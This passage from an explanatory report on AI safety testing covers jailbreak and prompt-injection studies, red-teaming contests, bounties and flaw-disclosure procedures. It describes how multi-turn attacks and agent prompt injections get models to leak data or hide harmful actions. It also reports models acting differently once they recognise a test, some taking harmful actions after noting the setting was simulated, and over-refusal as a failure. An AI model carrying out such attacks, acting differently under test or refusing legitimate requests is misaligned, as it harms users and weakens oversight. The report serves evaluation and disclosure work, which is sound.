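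The levels also don't depend on what a file contains, so deleting the only copy of a thesis (L3) ranks below emailing a lunch menu to the attacker (L4). A company using the scale would have to judge how much each loss matters. It would also have to reassess which actions are reversible, because a drive that keeps old versions turns some L3 actions into L2.

### Refusals and single prompts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, defines a safety test as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The company writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its recommendations come from experience rather than a controlled experiment, so its claims about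 how tests mislead need support from elsewhere.

Anthropic criticizes the use of the refusal rate, the share of sensitive requests that a model declines, as a safety measure. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on such a test and still leave a person in danger without support. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as saying that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Biology and computer security raise a similar problem, because the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Anthropic wants models to help with the legitimate purpose but withhold operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and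 how often it rejects harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published less than three weeks later, introduced an index that does this. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. A combined score can mislead when read alone. Under a simple average of the two kinds of request, a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both get 50%. Buyers need to see the two rates separately because the mistakes that are acceptable in a children's homework helper differ from those that are acceptable in a tool for security professionals.

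Testers can also score the behaviour they care about instead of refusals. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published a study of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. The study scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

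Anthropic also criticizes single-prompt tests, since a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Kumari gives the example of a user who builds up a romance scam from questions that each look innocent on their own. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and it fails the tested model if any response in the conversation is inappropriate. This strict rule magnifies the effect of a judge's false positives, as does counting a success in at least one of many tries.

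### Attacks that continue after a refusal

Some experiments support Anthropic's point about conversations, though not all of them isolate it. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies. It used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco reports single-prompt ASRs from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn ASRs from 7.89% to 88.30%.

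GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent on single prompts to nearly 25% in conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who relied on the single-prompt results could have picked a model that does comparatively badly in longer conversations.

Amazon's three Nova models moved in the opposite direction. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high ASR on single prompts and the lowest of any model in conversations, at about 8%. An attacker with several turns can open with the same message as an attacker with one, and should therefore succeed at least as often, apart from chance. The two tests must have differed in something besides conversation length, such as the requests or the way the attacker opened. Cisco's figures are good evidence that the two tests rank models differently,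 but weaker evidence of how much an attacker gains from each additional turn.

The same study includes a cleaner comparison, in which one setting was changed on one model. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn ASR, 88%, with reasoning off, its default setting. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that figure. None of the public benchmarks or model cards Cisco reviewed reported this kind of variation. Anyone who tests the model with reasoning on but deploys it with the default setting is deploying a much less safe system than the one they tested.

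Averages over different types of attack hide variation too. Cisco grouped its conversations into five strategies, and within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. It recommends monitoring each strategy separately, even for models with a low overall rate.

Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran a similar comparison on agents, which can act as well as write. Petersen describes their system, STING, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*. An AI attacker divides a harmful goal into steps, writes a request for each and adapts later requests to what the agent does. Across 176 harmful scenarios, these attacks consistently succeeded more often than single-prompt tests. For some models, the agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks. Completion rates were very similar in all seven languages the researchers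 tried, although they had expected attacks in less widely used languages to work better.

STING also records how quickly an attack succeeds. An agent that complies at the second request can have the same final ASR as one that first complies at the twentieth. Reporting success turn by turn lets readers choose the cut-off that matches their threat model. For example, a shop whose chatbot ends every conversation after five messages would care mostly about attacks that succeed within the first five.

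Tests with adaptive attackers are more realistic but less controlled. The attacker reacts to each model's answers, so no two models face the same messages, and a change in the score may come from the model, the attacker or luck in the conversation. A more capable attacker model could raise every score. Fixed attacks avoid this problem but tend to become outdated. The perfect results of three models in Owiredu-Ashley's experiment came from one standard, published attack, so they don't show how those models would respond to an attacker who wrote a new one.

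### From test scores to harm in use

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety tests as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the test measured and which claims that supports. Erez and colleagues measured disagreement between judges, which supports the claim that Garak's scores depend on the judge. Owiredu-Ashley's filtered episode supports the claim that AgentDojo's check can miss a leak. Both claims are about instruments, and a fairly small experiment can establish them because everything except the instrument stays the same.

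The rate of harm in use depends on facts that none of these experiments collected, including how often people attempt the attack. Suppose an attack gets the railway chatbot to reveal a stranger's travel dates 40% of the time. If ten in every million conversations contain such an attempt, the chatbot leaks dates four times per million conversations. If 1,000 do, it leaks them 400 times, though the ASR is still 40%. The amount of harm also depends on who gets the dates, because a stalker would use them differently from a bored colleague.

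The tested system may also differ from the one people use. Most outside evaluators send their prompts through an API, an interface that gives software direct access to a model, while most consumers use an app. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study this difference.

Models may behave differently under test as well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", the company's term for reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would misbehave. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some help in comparing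 models even though its failure rates were too high.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it simulated the circumstances of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. In every case, the model took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

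Watching real use avoids the artificial setting, but according to OpenAI, monitors can miss misbehaviour and rare failures may take a long time to appear. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents anyone from learning what the model would have done without it.

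## Contests, bounties and expert hours as measures of success

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work. Testers can also record how much time, skill or money they spent before one worked. Measuring effort suits the search for a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with many of the requests it is meant to refuse, because an attacker who has found one has little need for another.

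### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long experts take to find jailbreaks. The institute (AISI) is a government body that attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. AISI looks for jailbreaks that leave the answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

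The expert attacking the first system needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. Expert hours therefore measure how long an attack takes to discover, and if somebody publishes the new jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes. The comparison also rests on one search per system, so a lucky guess could have changed either figure substantially.

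AISI's later results concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. AISI had already found that jailbreaks are often much easier to find for other kinds of misuse than for biology, so comparing six hours for cyberattacks with seven for biology doesn't show whether safeguards improved.

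In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 using random combinations and 500 with expert guidance. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. The accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost of finding one at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI concludes that the cost for those two exceeds $14,200.

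AISI broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly and FAR.AI couldn't break it, but both results can be right. OpenAI says it dealt with the specific attacks AISI had reported before the release, and FAR.AI tried only combinations of known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones. The $14,200 is best read as the cost of a failed search with public methods. Someone with a new idea might spend much less to break the model. FAR.AI is fairly open about this and describes its standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure.

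### Contests that pay for many breaks

Public contests use many more attackers. The 2023 DEF CON exercise was an early example, and the startup Gray Swan has since run larger contests on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The last two rows of the table are calculated by division.

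| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

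In the 2025 challenge, participants tried to make anonymous agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Gray Swan awarded prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first. Automated judges scored the attacks, and AISI's experts handled appeals. Participants got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour.

The later contest had a stricter criterion for success. Participants attacked by prompt injection, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 (about 1 in 200) to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 1 in 12). In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5.

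Anthropic proposed this contest, and its Claude models did best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so the participants could hardly have favoured one company on purpose. But several of the companies helped design the scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The paper describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted instruction, which seems too strong because more skilled attackers could push the rates up. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off their filters. But the attackers had only one turn and couldn't adapt to the agent's reply, and there is no reason to think that the best attackers in the world entered. The rates also rest on one run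 of each attack, and many attacks that had worked failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a model developer. The report, published in November, also announces a three-week bounty with large prizes for attacks on agents in their production software. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but Reflection is a sponsor and the report gives no results.

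### Bounties that pay for one

Anthropic's bounties reward a much rarer result, the universal jailbreak. In one bounty, Anthropic asked outsiders to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype filter system called Constitutional Classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, but nobody earned the reward of up to $15,000 (The Decoder, 2025).

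Anthropic also reports that the first generation of these filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This rate and the bounty may not describe exactly the same version, but they illustrate why the two measures can diverge. Even when 4.4% of attacks get through, an attacker may struggle to find one method that gets every answer a weapons project would need.

Anthropic next ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels that each had a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned $55,000 between them, and one passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The participants, questions and prizes had all changed, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.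 But it showed within a week that 3,000 hours without anyone breaking the defence weren't proof that it was solid.

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It now runs a standing bounty programme for its deployed models, and the programme also serves as a reporting channel.

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology. For GPT-5, it offered $25,000 to the first person who could get answers to ten questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the same sum for five questions. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier bounty. An unclaimed $50,000 reward would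 be decent evidence of a strong safeguard if outsiders knew how many people had tried and for how long.

### What no breaks can prove

Suppose 300 people each try once to get a stranger's travel dates out of the railway chatbot, independently of one another, and all of them fail. By the calculation Kaur used for a clean test, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a single attempt works, is the value at which 300 failures in a row have a 5% chance:

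(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. After n independent attempts without a success, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

The bound applies to each attempt, so the risk over many attempts can be much higher. If p were 1%, the next 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one break.

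FAR.AI's random attacks come close to meeting the rule's assumptions, because a random process assembled each one without using earlier results. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 such attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance that the next attack of the same kind is one. That bound can't be extended to attacks by experts. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones, a rate about 12 times as high.

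Human attackers break the assumptions partly because they learn from one attempt to the next, which is why Kaur would count a hundred such attempts as one trial. If the 300 attempts on the chatbot were 100 variations on each of three ideas, n might be closer to 3 than to 300. The rule of three is too crude for such a small n, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), gives an upper bound of 63%.

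Attackers also share what they learn. Once somebody posts a method that works, p jumps for everyone, however many people had failed before. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that covered 21 scenarios and nine models and arguably count as one finding. For several models, the number of breaks also began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which a tester who stopped at 300 would have missed. Participants may have found an effective method and reused it.

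Breaks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model over the whole contest, which is some evidence that learning did not dominate. But participants could switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, and someone who masters an easy target and then moves to a hard one will show no improvement in the totals.

The rule also works for hours if breaks arrive at a constant rate. No break in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours. If the 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge had each worked nine hours (an invented figure), that rate would produce about three universal jailbreaks on average. Finding no break in 3,000 hours was therefore compatible with what happened in February, even without allowing for learning.

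### Who enters, and for how much

A few skilled people contributed a large share of the breaks in the prompt-injection contest. If they had not taken part, the same models might have looked considerably safer. Private bounties draw on an even smaller group because the company chooses among applicants, and people willing to sign an agreement with OpenAI are probably not the ones who want to build a weapon.

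The pay is low. If one person had won Anthropic's $15,000 prize, participants would have earned at most $5 an hour on average. Some people compete for reputation or out of curiosity, but an expert who can sell her time, or who has a method worth keeping secret, has little financial reason to enter. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early contest with $37,500 in prizes, of which the winner got $5,000 in cash. Prizes have grown since then, and OpenAI put up $500,000 for a contest in August 2025. It is unclear how much difference the money makes. OpenAI doubled the reward for its GPT-5.5 challenge during testing, which could have allowed a comparison, but the announcement gives no figures for participants or breaks.

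The rules also influence what people look for. Paying by the number of breaks encourages participants to stay with easy targets. A bounty that pays only for the first complete solution may encourage them to keep partial results to themselves, although OpenAI can make smaller awards at its discretion.

Most of these events also have a narrow scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, so it didn't test the same model in ChatGPT. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, criticizes the $500,000 contest more broadly. She objects that it asked for flaws nobody had reported before, which left out familiar harms such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and that it was unclear which known flaws OpenAI had dealt with. She also asks who decides what counts as evidence. In all of these bounties, the company whose model is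 being attacked decides.

None of these studies compared its results with records of misuse, so whether the results predict real misuse is an open question. There are reasons to expect a weak connection. Attackers can choose their model, so the $58 for Grok 4.5 may matter more than the $14,200 for its competitors. AISI notes that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it, and it expects novices to take far longer than its experts to develop such a jailbreak.

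The results also go out of date when models change. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's system card on "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its new models. In response, OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. An unclaimed bounty on the previous version would have been poor evidence that the new models resisted jailbreaks.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

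In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public ranking covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the first results. For prompt injection, the tracker measures resistance to a fixed amount of effort by recording whether an attack on an agent succeeds within 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The limit of 15 matters because Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

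Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the ranking will start a "race to the top". The ranking could also help companies that want to run an open model themselves and need to know how it behaves without extra protection.

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers an automated red-teaming product, Shade, which developers have used to evaluate their models. AI companies sponsor its contests, and it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. The tracker therefore ranks some of the firm's partners, though Nvidia's last place on prompt injection suggests that partnership doesn't guarantee a good score. Large gaps between models are also good advertising for services that find and close them.

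Independent replication would be more conclusive, but it requires access to the attacks. After the prompt-injection contest, Gray Swan published the test environment and 95 attacks on one open model. It gave each participating company the attacks on that company's own models, and only the British and American government institutes received everything. Restricting access makes sense because a public list of working attacks would help attackers. But if Gray Swan handles the tracker the same way, most outsiders will have to take the ranking on trust.

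## Proposed procedures for reporting and disclosing AI flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Most proposals start from *coordinated disclosure*, a procedure that computer security developed over about three decades. The finder first tells the parties able to fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. For ordinary software, this takes five steps:

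1. *Report.* The finder privately sends the software's maker a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
2. *Acknowledgement.* The maker confirms that the report has arrived and says when to expect an answer.
3. *Triage.* Engineers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and work out which products have it.
4. *Repair.* The maker writes and tests a patch.
5. *Publication.* The maker releases the patch with a public notice, and the finder can publish her own account. The flaw often gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that people who run the software can check whether they have fixed it.

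If a flaw affects several makers' systems, or a maker doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator contacts the makers and tries to get them to agree on a date for making the flaw public.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no public reporting channel for 36% of the vendors, and only 18% of vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

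### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

A security team may reject reports of flaws that aren't security bugs, such as the railway chatbot's worse refund advice for people who write poor English. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to their vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The 41% may be too high, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage.

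AI failures may also occur only some of the time. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's travel dates in 3% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74) and may close the report as mistaken. Developers can change a hosted model without users noticing, so the finder may be unable to show later that the flaw existed.

Repair is also harder, because retraining the model takes time and can affect unrelated behaviour. Adding a filter is quicker but may block only the reported wording. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness that can't be repaired as a class of flaws, and each working attack as a separate flaw within it. A developer could then close individual reports while acknowledging that the class remains open, as the computer industry does with Spectre.

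Finally, an attack that works on one developer's model often works on others. The person who finds it may not know which products contain the affected models, and if one of the models is open, its developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI meant to address these differences. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, two of them, Longpre and Appel, explain that researchers often don't report flaws at all, or tell only one of the developers whose models are affected.

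The proposal's first part is a standard flaw report. For the railway chatbot, a tester might fill it in like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The railway's chatbot and, if she knows it, the underlying model |
| Timestamps | When she ran the tests |
| Description | The chatbot reveals another passenger's travel dates |
| Reproduction | Her exact messages, in order |
| Policy violated | The railway's promise to keep bookings private |
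| Tags | Privacy; passengers affected; name of the model |
| Frequency | 12 successes in 100 attempts |

The frequency field helps engineers reproduce failures that occur only sometimes. An engineer who knows to expect 12 successes in 100 tries won't give up after five. But a company that ranked reports by frequency alone would repeat the mistakes people make with attack success rates.

In the second part of the proposal, developers would publish rules of engagement for testers and promise *safe harbour*, meaning no legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the rules. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of those clauses would rule out much ordinary testing. Developers would also offer a reporting interface where testers can stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces and repairs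 the flaw. Many companies provide only an email address, which doesn't do this well. Developers would also pay *flaw bounties* for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security bugs.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass reports to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Majumdar and colleagues describe how the centre could route reports through subscriptions to tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

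A centre that knew only about models might send a report about the railway chatbot to the wrong company, which supports Sinha and colleagues' case against separate institutions for AI. But the existing centres have less experience with flaws such as biased advice, and adding AI specialists to them might address both problems.

### Protection for testers

Testers need to know before they start whether a company could sue them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a test for biased answers may not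 count as security research.

HackerOne (2026), which hosts many companies' reporting programmes, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. It covers work such as probing for unintended outputs or ways around safeguards. HackerOne considers security research to be in good faith if the researcher is trying to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make the technology or its users safer. Extortion is an example of bad faith.

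HackerOne recommends that protection apply automatically, without the researcher first accepting terms, and that the company not be able to withdraw it or decide alone what counts as good faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne says they should look to common practice. This is better for researchers than a promise that only the company interprets, but nobody has the final say. A company that believes a researcher acted in bad faith can still argue that she was never protected.

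The safe harbour is also optional for each company, and adopting it doesn't expand the list of products that people may test. A company that promises not to sue might still close a tester's account, which could end her research as effectively as a lawsuit.

### FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system that covers part of the coordination centre's job. They first compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form that MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs for reporting attacks on AI systems. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the tester had used a website, an API or another company's product, but most systems recorded the model's name without these details. Only CERT and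 Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already made the flaw public.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The software suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw.

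If the answer to the third question is "yes", the normal process stops and the reporter gets directions to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, nine of them at AI developers. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form, while the companies and agencies that receive reports wanted more detail. The team renamed the field "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", since the old label could sound like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter. It also separated harm to individuals from harm to society, because slightly misleading answers that do little harm to one person may do a lot when they reach millions.

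These sessions tested whether people could use the form, and most of the experts came from North America and Europe. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports through the system, but receiving a report doesn't oblige them to act on it.

Under this system, the reporter decides who gets the report and when to publish it. By default, the system doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal. But somebody else then has to negotiate a common publication date when several developers share a flaw.

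### One flaw in three developers' models

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection that makes AI assistants send their user's private files to a stranger. She tries it 100 times on each of three models, from developers A, B and C, using only her own test accounts. It works 70 times on A's model, 30 on B's and 6 on C's. The railway's chatbot runs on B's model. The table shows one way to apply the 2025 proposal, with a coordination centre.

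| Step | What happens | Who learns about it | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | She records her attempts, the dates and the model versions | Nobody else | Everything |
| Report | She sends a standard report to the centre, which passes it on | The centre and the three developers' security teams | Her name, if she wishes; each developer's success rate, from its rivals |
| Triage | Each developer tries to reproduce the flaw | The centre and the researcher hear the results | Each developer's logs and repair plans |
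| Temporary protection | B warns the companies that build on its model | The software firm and the railway | The working attack |
| Repair | A and B add filters within 30 days; C asks for 150 days to retrain its model | The centre and the researcher, who repeats her tests | The whole matter, from the general public |
| Publication | The centre and the researcher publish a joint notice | Everyone learns which products were affected, what could happen and what users can do | The working attack, if it still succeeds on any model |

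C's request is the hardest part. If A and B announce their fixes on day 30, attackers may guess that C has the same flaw. If everyone waits until day 150, C's users remain exposed for four more months without knowing it. One reasonable compromise is to warn C's business customers on day 30, since they can restrict what the assistant may send, and to let the centre grant the extension only if C shows progress.

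C might also dismiss a flaw that appears in 6% of attempts. But an attacker who can send the malicious text 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A comparable attack on OpenAI's own agents would qualify for its current bounty only if it worked at least half the time.

Passing the report along can also expose the researcher to legal action from companies that never promised not to sue her. GitHub, the software-hosting company, reduces this risk by telling an affected third party about a flaw only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party to promise not to sue her. It shares her name only with her written permission.

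### What the developers' programmes accept

The main developers' programmes most often accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors' policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type of flaw. Unauthorized access to data was in scope in 9 of 9 cases and prompt injection in 10 of 14. Jailbreaks were in scope in only 3 of 11 cases and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in 1 of 7.

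The companies give different reasons. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible. The first reason makes sense when a jailbreak only makes a chatbot rude to the user, but much less sense when it produces instructions the user could use to harm other people. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks. Its programme for AI vulnerabilities accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and of attacks that copy a model, which threaten the company's own property.

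Meta excluded behaviour that people "cannot consistently" reproduce. Microsoft published a separate table for judging the severity of AI flaws, which makes its decisions easier to predict. Anthropic invited reports on any safety concern about Claude. It runs its bounty for universal jailbreaks alongside an ordinary channel for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI's policy has changed since the study. Up to August 2025, its bug bounty excluded problems with the content of model responses. OpenAI argued that such problems usually need substantial research and can't be fixed directly. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that aren't conventional security flaws. It covers prompt injections that take over someone's agent, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme.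 Researchers can apply to private campaigns on particular harms, such as OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

A tester who finds a way to get dangerous biological information out of a model may therefore have no public bounty to claim, while someone who finds a leak of OpenAI's trade secrets can claim one. The company may have good reasons to keep the biology programme private, but the difference affects which flaws outsiders look for.

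Legal terms also vary. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The companies that mentioned AI generally had more detailed policies, so this doesn't mean that thinking about AI made them more protective. Nearly half of these policies also required researchers to comply with laws or regulations. Such requirements often refer only to "all applicable laws", which leaves the researcher to work out which laws apply.

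Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward flaw reports to that developer or tell researchers whose model they use. Forwarding seems better for the railway's passengers, who have no reason to know what a foundation model is.

### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all of its members signed in March 2025. They agreed to share information about flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

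A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety measures. The exchange is confidential and has rules to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. The update doesn't include how many flaws were shared or repaired, or how quickly members shared the information.

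This may explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Developers may share them privately. But a researcher who told only OpenAI about a flaw could not tell whether Google had heard of it, so she would still be wise to report it to both.

The Frontier Model Forum keeps this exchange separate from mandatory reports to governments. In its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns against systems in which sharing information accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. Companies might share less if every warning to a competitor started a regulatory process. But the separation also keeps the exchange out of public view, so outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a warning.

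Two newer projects could make sharing easier. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A shared rating could help developers agree on which flaws deserve a long delay before disclosure, though the companies that wrote it would also be rating flaws in their own products.

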